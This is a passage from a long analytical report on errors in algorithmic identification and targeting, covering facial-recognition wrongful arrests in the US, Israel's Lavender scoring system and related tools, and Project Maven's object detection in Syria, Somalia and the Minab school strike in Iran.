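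West Fargo's investigator had the same match and, according to the lawsuit, did not seek a warrant because nothing corroborated it. This is the closest the cases come to a controlled comparison, because two departments had the same match for the same series of crimes and made opposite decisions. The software's error therefore did not make the arrest inevitable.

The city and the detective answered the lawsuit in November 2026. They deny presenting Lipps as positively identified and say investigators used other methods alongside face recognition. They admit that Fargo police had no written policy on the technology and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

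### When the software is right

A similar confusion led to the arrest of a supermarket manager in Jacksonville whom WUSF calls Nick. In May 2025, a man on a dating app sent sexual messages and two photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Officers told Nick that they had used face recognition to identify him as the man in the photographs. The match was correct, but the sender had taken the pictures from the internet without Nick's knowledge.

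Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his two young children. He lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. The real sender had a conviction for the same kind of offence, and the photographs he sent did not match the picture on his own profile. Officers could have found him through the account's digital records.

Greater accuracy would not have helped Nick, because the search correctly identified the face in the pictures, but the officers needed to know who had sent them.

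### How many people police have wrongly arrested

Dillon and Richardson are two of the 15 people in the United States known to have gone through such an arrest, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16.

These totals are minimums, because they include only cases in which somebody learned that software was involved and made it public. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank's investigator had identified her through face recognition and told the police, who did not mention the face recognition when they sought charges. According to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, Williams did not find out for years, and by then the ACLU believed the deadline for a lawsuit had passed. Defendants who plead guilty to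 get out of jail may never learn that face recognition was used.

The public also learns of these arrests late. In the 12 cases for which the ACLU's complaint gives dates for both the arrest and the first public report, the median delay is between nine and ten months. The longest delay, in Kimberlee Williams's case, was almost five years. The complaint does not name Nick or Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in January 2025 after a false match in Kentucky.

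The fifteen known cases show how the checks fail, but they can't provide an error rate because no one has published the number of searches or of arrests that followed them. The cases are also a biased sample of police work, because leads that detectives check and drop, for example after finding that the person was 400 miles away, don't result in lawsuits or news reports.

The same gap limits what the cases can show about race. Most of the people wrongly arrested are people of colour, and Black people are the largest group, according to Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The software may confuse some groups' faces more often, but mugshot galleries also reflect whom police have arrested before, and officers may search for some suspects, or believe some denials, more readily than others. Fifteen arrests are too few to separate these causes. Richardson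 attributes his arrest partly to racial profiling, while the sheriff's office rejects any assumption that the technology discriminates by skin tone.

### "Only a lead"

Police departments usually reply that a match is only an investigative lead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer came to him with a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". In Richardson's case, the sheriff's office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox". Jacksonville Beach had a written order that results are "strictly investigative leads", and Clearview makes agencies acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive", as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* notes.

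This describes the rules accurately. One can check whether officers followed them by excluding the match and everything derived from it, then seeing what evidence remains against the person arrested.

According to Dillon's lawyers, nothing independent of the face match corroborated it. The line-up derived from the match, and the remaining evidence pointed away from him. In Richardson's case, the sheriff's office refers to "other evidence gathered during the investigation" but has not publicly described it, and Reason could identify only the line-ups. In Lipps's case, the only known further step was that the Fargo detective compared the video with more pictures of her. That comparison does not corroborate the match, because the software had also picked her for her face.

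A rule that requires officers to investigate further therefore achieves little unless it specifies how. The Jacksonville Beach order required action to rest on "the agency's own identity determination" but did not define one, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a line-up was enough. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He allowed Osorio's lawsuit against a detective to go ahead but has not decided whether Osorio's account is true.

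Under the department's policy, a match already could not establish probable cause without further investigation. But according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective wrote in his sworn statement only that he had found Osorio's mugshot "using investigative tools" and that it matched the man on the bank's video. Anyone reading the statement before approving the warrant could not have learned from it that software had suggested the name.

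## Thresholds, volume and short reviews in Israel's Lavender system

The judge who approved the warrant for Osorio could not see that software had suggested him, and senior Israeli commanders reportedly could not tell whether software had suggested a target. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also published in the NZ Herald, describes intelligence reports that recommended targets without showing whether they came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official was not sure that the people who prepared the reports knew either.

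Lavender, the best known of these algorithms, scores people in Gaza as suspected militants. The public learned of it on 3 April 2024 from *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza described the system anonymously. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's first report relies on the same witnesses.

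The army needed such a system because it had changed its targeting policy. In earlier wars, it used the term "human target" for senior operatives whom its policy allowed it to kill at home, among civilians. An officer had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his house and establish when he was there, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

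### Learning from known members

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Like SKYNET, it learns from the records of known members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Sami, the phone repairer, would match the feature about changing phones, as would many other people in a war.

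In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch (2024) believes is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers train the model on data about some known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. Since the larger group includes undiscovered members, a high score for someone in it may be a mistake or a discovery, and the training data can't show which.

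One common solution is to assume that the known members are a random sample of all members. Suppose the army knows one member in five, and 6% of the people with a certain pattern of calls are known members. Then about 30% of the people with that pattern are members, known or unknown (6% ÷ 0.2). In general,

chance of being a member = chance of being a known member / *c*,

where *c* is the share of all members whom the army already knows. The army has not published how Lavender's engineers dealt with this problem, but the assumption looks doubtful in Gaza. If Israel had mostly tracked senior members, a model fitted to their records might give a low score to a junior fighter and a high one to a civilian who often talks to commanders.

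Some of the training examples were reportedly not fighters. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He objected that this trained Lavender to detect civilian patterns of communication. A rescue worker who is on call at night and phones dozens of colleagues after an air strike would then resemble the "known members" because some of those members were rescue workers.

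### Lowering the threshold

Officers choose the score above which Lavender marks a person as a potential target. The head of data science said in his talk, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". B. told +972 that the threshold changed with the demand for targets. On days when the army had run out of targets, it "attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted at his team to bring more. At its peak, the system's list had 37,000 people on it, or about one resident in 62, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

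Lowering a threshold can only lengthen the list. It also lowers precision, provided that people with higher scores really are more likely to be members, because everyone it adds has a lower score than everyone already there. The figures below are invented, apart from the total of 37,000:

| Threshold | People marked | Members | Not members | Precision of the whole list | Precision among those just added |
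|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% | 60% |

The last column matters most on the kind of day B. described. If the army has already attacked everyone it can find with a score above 80 and lowers the threshold to 70, all its new targets come from the 17,000 people it has just added. Four in ten of these people are not members, although the precision of the whole list is still 76%.

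A man with a score of 74 would be a target on a quiet day but not on a busy one, without any new evidence about him. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their study of Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock say the army fits the list to the aircraft and bombs available. A ranking can contain information wherever the army draws the line, so Rehak goes somewhat too far when he concludes that the scores never provided a real basis for the strikes. But whether a man is a fighter doesn't depend on how many aircraft are free, so there should be a score below which the army attacks nobody on the basis of Lavender's scores. The army has not published one.

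Officers could also lengthen the list by widening the definition of a Hamas operative. B. said they sometimes did this, and the system then listed civil defence personnel and police officers, on whom he thought it "a shame to waste bombs". Under the wider definition, a police officer counts as a correct suggestion, so the measured precision does not necessarily fall.

Pressure for targets may have come from the prime minister. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (2026), an openly hostile report by Turkey's state broadcaster, relays a later +972 investigation into the first days of the war. In this account, the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000 and, when told that these were the approved targets, replied that he did not care about targets. Lavender does not come up in the exchange,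 and Netanyahu was talking about flattening buildings. But if the account is accurate, it shows the sort of demand that the officers below him had to meet.

### What the 10% measured

Nearly every account of Lavender states that it was wrong about 10% of the time. The figure comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, according to +972's sources. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the result.

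Lavender's reported precision was 90%, which means that 10% of the 37,000 people it marked, or 3,700 people, were marked wrongly. They made up about 0.16% of everyone in Gaza who was not a member, close to the 0.18% of random phones that the NSA's first random forest flagged by mistake. Lavender's precision was still far higher than the NSA could have expected, because fighters made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users.

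The sample was large enough for its purpose. If it contained 300 people, sampling error would leave the true error rate between about 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. The more serious doubts are about what the staff counted as an error and which list they sampled.

+972 describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but B. said it showed that 10% of the targets were not members of the military wing. These standards differ because Hamas governed Gaza, and a clerk or a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it without having fought. If the staff counted such people as correctly marked, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters. One officer asked whether a man who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, was an operative, and called the boundary vague.

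The evidence the staff used is also unknown. If they looked up the same phone records and contacts that Lavender had used, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes.

The 10% error rate applies only to the threshold in use on the day of the check. In the invented table, a sample taken at a threshold of 80 would have a 10% error rate. Applying that rate to the later list of 37,000 gives 3,700 wrongly marked people, but the table has 8,800 such people. Nobody has reported a second sample at a lower threshold, so 3,700 is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

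B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost someone. He may have been right about grieving soldiers, but no source gives an error rate for the older process, in which officers built a case against each person, so Lavender's error rate can't be compared with it.

### Twenty seconds per person

The officers said that after the sample check, they had to treat Lavender's output practically as an order and did not have to look at the data behind it. The only remaining check on junior targets was whether the person was a man. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", said B., who reviewed dozens of targets a day.

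The review had no step that could have cleared a male civilian, even if the reviewer had spent an hour listening for a man's voice. That check would have caught half of Lavender's errors if they had fallen equally on men and women. But the errors that the officers listed included policemen, civil defence workers and people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and most of these were probably men. B. said that the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check could catch a phone that had passed to a wife, but not these cases.

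Reviewing the full list would have taken very different amounts of time depending on the standard. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a suggestion from Lavender or from Gospel, the system for buildings, took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The ten-minute row is only an illustration:

| Time per person | Hours for 37,000 people | Hours each if 300 soldiers shared the work |
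|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 | 21 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

Reviewing each person for ten minutes would have taken 300 soldiers less than three eight-hour shifts each. Many of them had other work, including Gospel's suggestions, and if only 30 were free, it would have taken them about 26 shifts each, which was slow for an army in a hurry but possible. Spending five hours on each person would not have been feasible for a list this long. With or without software, the army could not have kept its old standard of building a full case against each target once it decided to target every junior member.

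B.'s own figures suggest that he had time for longer checks. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a working day. The checks seem to have been short because the rule was that nothing else needed checking. Another officer explained that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, but that for a junior militant the army would accept the software's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

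### Following a phone home

The army still had to find each marked man. Nearly everyone in Gaza had a family home on record, so its systems could automatically link each person to a house. Officers then copied names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details.

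According to the officers, the army entered several thousand people into the tracking programs in the first two weeks, including members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had taken part in the attack of 7 October. Later it entered everyone whom Lavender had marked. The number of people entered also depended on the demand for targets. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time and struck him as a serious decision only afterwards.

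The alert locates a phone, which may not be with its owner. Human Rights Watch considers neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough to place a particular person in a particular building, and the war had damaged Gaza's phone network and cut off its electricity. +972 Magazine reports that the army several times destroyed a house at night when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. The system also tracked the phones of targets' children, according to TRT Haber's summary of the later investigation, and a child's phone is even less reliable for locating the father.

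For some targets the army had better evidence of who was at home. A soldier told the Washington Post that the army had obtained live photographs of people in their houses and matched them against the faces of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared accurate, but some of his colleagues were worried because nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members, which a photograph could not show.

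According to United Nations figures cited by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with a policy of bombing people at home, but it does not show how often Lavender had chosen the home, because Gospel also reportedly listed suspected militants' family houses as targets.

### The deaths allowed for each target

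Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit started at 15, fell to five after a week, which made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home, and then rose again. The army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. The Washington Post gives similar numbers from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. It also quotes a former army legal adviser who said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant.

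This limit could affect the number of civilian deaths far more than Lavender's errors did. If the army carried out 100 strikes on people Lavender had marked, ten of them wrongly, and every strike reached a limit of 15 civilians, it would kill 90 militants, ten wrongly marked people and 1,500 others. Eliminating Lavender's errors would save the ten wrongly marked people, while cutting the limit to five would save 1,000 of the others.

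These are upper limits, so the actual number of deaths per strike was presumably often lower. Rehak instead treats the limit as a minimum when he calculates that 100 targets meant "at least" 1,500 deaths. Still, the officers' accounts suggest that the limit had real consequences. Three of them said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

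Applying a limit also requires knowing how many people are in the building. A soldier told the Washington Post that in one campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the building showed green and went to a commander for a decision. In a family of ten, if four were small children without phones and four had phones with dead batteries, only two people would appear on the network, or 20%. A district average is also a poor guide to any one building, where several displaced families may be sheltering together.

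### The army's denial and the officers' accounts

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm case by case. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

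The denial of prediction is the hardest part to believe. The year before, Unit 8200's head of data science had publicly described a predictive tool and said that it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. The word "database" may be accurate but incomplete, since a database can store scores that a model has calculated.

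The army's statement about verification is good evidence of what the directives required, and the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did, so the two accounts can both be true. A later explanation from June 2024, which *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises, also sets out what analysts must do but gives no figures on how often they did it.

The officers are first-hand witnesses, and some of what they said was against their own interest. B. admitted to approving people for bombing based on the sound of a voice. But six people can't establish how common this was across an army, and they disagree about when it happened. According to +972's sources, the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, and "everyone" Lavender had marked entered the tracking programs some weeks later. But one of the six, E., said that the mass bombing of junior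 militants lasted only for the first week or two, and that the army then stopped to save bombs. If E. is right, the mass bombing ended at about the time the others say the army adopted Lavender's lists. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates loosely. Their accounts are not enough to work out how many people the army killed because of a Lavender score.

The Washington Post's investigation is the most useful check on them because it draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, though some of its anonymous sources could be the same people. It confirms the score, several of the features and the heavy demand for targets, but its picture of human review is more mixed. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a suggestion from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, soldiers in the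 Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's suggestion, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. One person thought it acceptable in a war that "they cut the work in half", but said the problem was that they sometimes "cut all the work".

Kahn and colleagues make a stronger claim in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They write that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post's investigation, which supports the second claim much better than the first. It shows that many reviews took longer than 20 seconds, but it also includes a separate report of reviewers checking that targets were men.

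The two claims can both be true, because a commander's rule can be the reason a review takes 20 seconds. B. said that the protocol required him to check one thing and that he had "zero added value". He did not say that he trusted the software too much. If anyone did, it was more likely the commanders who approved its lists based on one sample and then let the threshold fall.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Its author had earlier believed that such models played a limited part in targeting, but writes that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The army has released none of the records that could settle the dispute, which are the threshold used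 each day, the time each reviewer spent, and the results of the sample check.

Much of the later commentary adds no new evidence about the early weeks. Woodcock and Rehak rely largely on reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham and the Associated Press. Their interview also mentions 850,000 detections between October 2023 and the end of 2025, about 1,000 a day, and Woodcock infers that the army targeted up to half of Gaza's population and infrastructure, or more. The 850,000 figure comes from the arms company Elbit Systems, covers Lebanon as well as Gaza, and counts things detected in real time, so it can't be added to Lavender's 37,000 or compared with it.

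### Choosing people to arrest in the West Bank

In the West Bank, Israeli forces use language software to find people to arrest. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes models that transcribe intercepted conversations, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew, and sort and search them. Two sources said the army uses these models to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source said one model searches for words that indicate "troublemaking", and that the army has tried to predict who might throw stones during raids.

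A commander who knew no Arabic used to depend on Unit 8200's language centres. Now he can read translated intercepts himself and choose suspects from a list that keeps growing in every Palestinian town. One source said the demand sometimes comes from a division commander who wants 100 arrests a month. Such a quota is a floating threshold, because the commander takes the 100 strongest cases available, however weak the hundredth is. Better software helps him reach 100 every month. Xinjiang's police also had quotas, but by some accounts they filled them with whoever was at hand.

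An internal audit found that some of the language tools misunderstood important slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and one person told the Washington Post that the army's system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Even a flawless translation does not show whether an angry man means what he says on the phone, and far more people voice anger at soldiers than attack them.

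The intelligence sources were less concerned about accuracy than about the number of arrests. Several said that a vague suspicion is often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and relies on secret evidence without charge or trial. Under that standard, software that finds something suspicious about many more people exposes many more people to detention, even if every intercept is genuine. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee any use of such tools through a rigorous process.

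Unit 8200 was also building a much larger language model, trained on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some from intercepted private conversations. Officers could ask it questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company's employees worked on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

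The army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week of the 7 October attack, according to internal company data that the Associated Press obtained and Fortune (2025) published. This figure measures computing use and does not show how much of the work involved choosing people to arrest or attack.

### The army's casualty database

*The Lavender precedent*, an article that the forum user Basic Glitch reposted, cites a 2025 report by Emma Graham-Harrison and Yuval Abraham on a classified Israeli army database. As of May 2025, the database identified about 9,000 of the 53,000 Palestinians killed in Gaza, or 17%, as combatants. The article infers that the other 83% were civilians, but some may have been fighters whom Israeli intelligence had never identified, so 83% is closer to an upper limit by this count.

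The 17% and Lavender's reported 90% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the army overstated the system's precision. The database counts everyone who died from any cause, including shelling, ground fighting and strikes on buildings that Gospel had suggested, whereas the sample check counted only the people Lavender had marked. If Lavender had never made a mistake and every strike had killed one militant and five civilians near him, combatants would still have made up only about 17% of the dead.

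## Object detection and target lists in US strikes

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting programme, usually starts with an object or a place, whereas Lavender starts with a person and officers then look for his house. Maven's software marks a vehicle in a drone video or ranks a building high on a list of targets, and soldiers may attack without learning who is inside.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it, and the company pulled out in 2018. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) divides the programme into image models and the Maven Smart System. The models search pictures and video from drones and satellites for objects. Commanders use the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir, to view those detections alongside other intelligence and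 plan strikes.

The image model and the platform can fail in different ways. The model may mistake a shed for a truck, while the platform may give a high rank to a building that the military has located correctly but misdescribed for years.

### What a detection establishes

An object detector learns from pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. It then draws boxes on new frames of video and gives each a class, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score. The operator sees only the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold.

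Maven's early models had trouble classifying objects. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the programme had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but that Microsoft, which built some of the models, found this too hard and cut the list to people and vehicles. An object in drone footage may cover as few as three pixels. Experienced analysts who watch such footage all day can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the models could not.

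A detection means that an object of a certain class is probably at a given place and time. If the object is a vehicle, a human still has to infer who is in it, where they are going and why. This hardly matters for a missile launcher, which is a military object whoever drives it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used the improved models to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". Manson describes one case in which Ukrainian forces were told of what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later. An ordinary car could belong to anyone, so detecting one is no evidence that its driver is a fighter.

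### Accuracy figures and their dates

The published accuracy figures are old and come from different models and conditions. Military Times repeated two of them in March 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites another from Manson's book.

| Date | Software | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First models, from 2017 | Maven | Below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, at times below 10% |
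| 2021 | An experimental US Air Force targeting model | About 25% in real conditions |
| Published in 2024 | Maven | About 60% overall, below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility (human analysts: 84%) |

None of these figures describes the models that the United States used against Iran in 2026, which may be much better.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous for a detector. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks. One model marks 60 of them and nothing else. Another marks all 100, along with 67 rocks, sheds and haystacks. The first model finds 60% of the trucks, and about 60% of the second model's marks are correct, so a report could describe either as 60% accurate. But the first model misses 40 trucks, while the second marks 67 objects that soldiers could attack by mistake.

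The Air Force model also gave a confidence score of 90% while it was right only about a quarter of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A high confidence threshold gives little protection against a model like this, because its mistakes also get high scores.

Even so, a model that is worse than an analyst can be useful because it can process all the video at once. If the 2024 figures are shares of objects found, an analyst with time for only a quarter of the video would find 21% of the objects (0.84 × 0.25), while the model would find 60% by running on all of it. Much of what the model adds is therefore in video that no analyst watched.

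### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

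The detector correctly marked a vehicle on the road, and a better model would have marked it too. Any mistake was in what people concluded from the detection. A vehicle moving near a raid at night might be carrying reinforcements, which gives a commander a reason to act fast, but it might equally be carrying labourers home.

No public account shows what the commander could see, how long he had, or whether anyone studied the video after the detection. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

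Without the software, the observers might not have noticed the vehicle in Barisha, and the three men might have got home. Engineers would normally treat a missed vehicle as an error to eliminate, but somebody has to judge each extra vehicle that a detector finds, sometimes in seconds. In the Barisha case, that judgment appears to have been wrong.

Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Other strikes may have begun with an AI detection even if no official has mentioned AI.

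### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon introduced the image models at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept's version has the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts, and the last row below follows from them:

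| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. This increase is uncertain because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only nine strikes. If the later share was only just above one in five, chance alone could easily produce the difference.

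One would expect more strikes from software meant to find more targets faster, but also from the rule changes President Donald Trump had made earlier in 2017. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* dates the change to March of that year, when he designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities", and reports that air strikes then increased dramatically. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, explains that the Pentagon moved approval away from the White House, let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes, and required less certainty about civilian casualties. The old standard required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed.

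The "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules. One of the incidents that Amnesty links to those rules occurred during these months, before Maven arrived. On 12 November 2017, three civilian men died after leaving their village to irrigate their fields, The Intercept (2019) reported. The directive is secret, and US Africa Command disputed one general's description of the new standards without giving its own.

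The death counts also vary by source. Airwars compiles its figures from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and documents released under freedom-of-information law, according to The Intercept (2020). Its online total, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that Airwars grades as fairly reported or that US forces have confirmed. The minimums for the two periods add up to 104, more than the 91 in the online total, so the comparison apparently includes weaker allegations or later revisions. The think tank New America has a much lower estimate of 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025).

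Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A proper test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which nobody outside the military can do. The analysis finds no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, and no basis for saying that it increased harm. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

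### From many feeds to a ranked list

Manson describes the Maven Smart System as a kind of Google Earth for war. Each white dot on its map carries information such as the coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system combines more than 150 data inputs. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the system can also suggest targets, help people rank them, and work out the munitions and fuel for each strike. By the spring of 2026, the US military had more than 25,000 accounts on it.

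Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, was reportedly part of this system when the war against Iran began. Accounts of its work differ widely. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, and considers language models a long way from making targeting decisions. These descriptions may partly overlap, since a summary of the documents about a site can affect how the site is ranked. None of the accounts establishes what part, if any, Claude had in the attack on the school in Minab.

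### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168.

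This suggestion identified a site, and nobody is known to have scored or identified any person there. The missiles appear to have hit the place planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what stood there.

The land had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American intelligence still listed it that way. Satellite images and interviews show how far the listing had fallen behind:

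- Between 2013 and 2016, a wall appeared between the school and the rest of the compound.
- By 2017, builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances.
- An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
- In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them.

The analyst's note should have saved the school, but it was in a tool with no connection to the database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder identifies this database as MIDB, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

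The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An internet search could have prompted doubts about the target that the database did not.

### Reviews that relied on one entry

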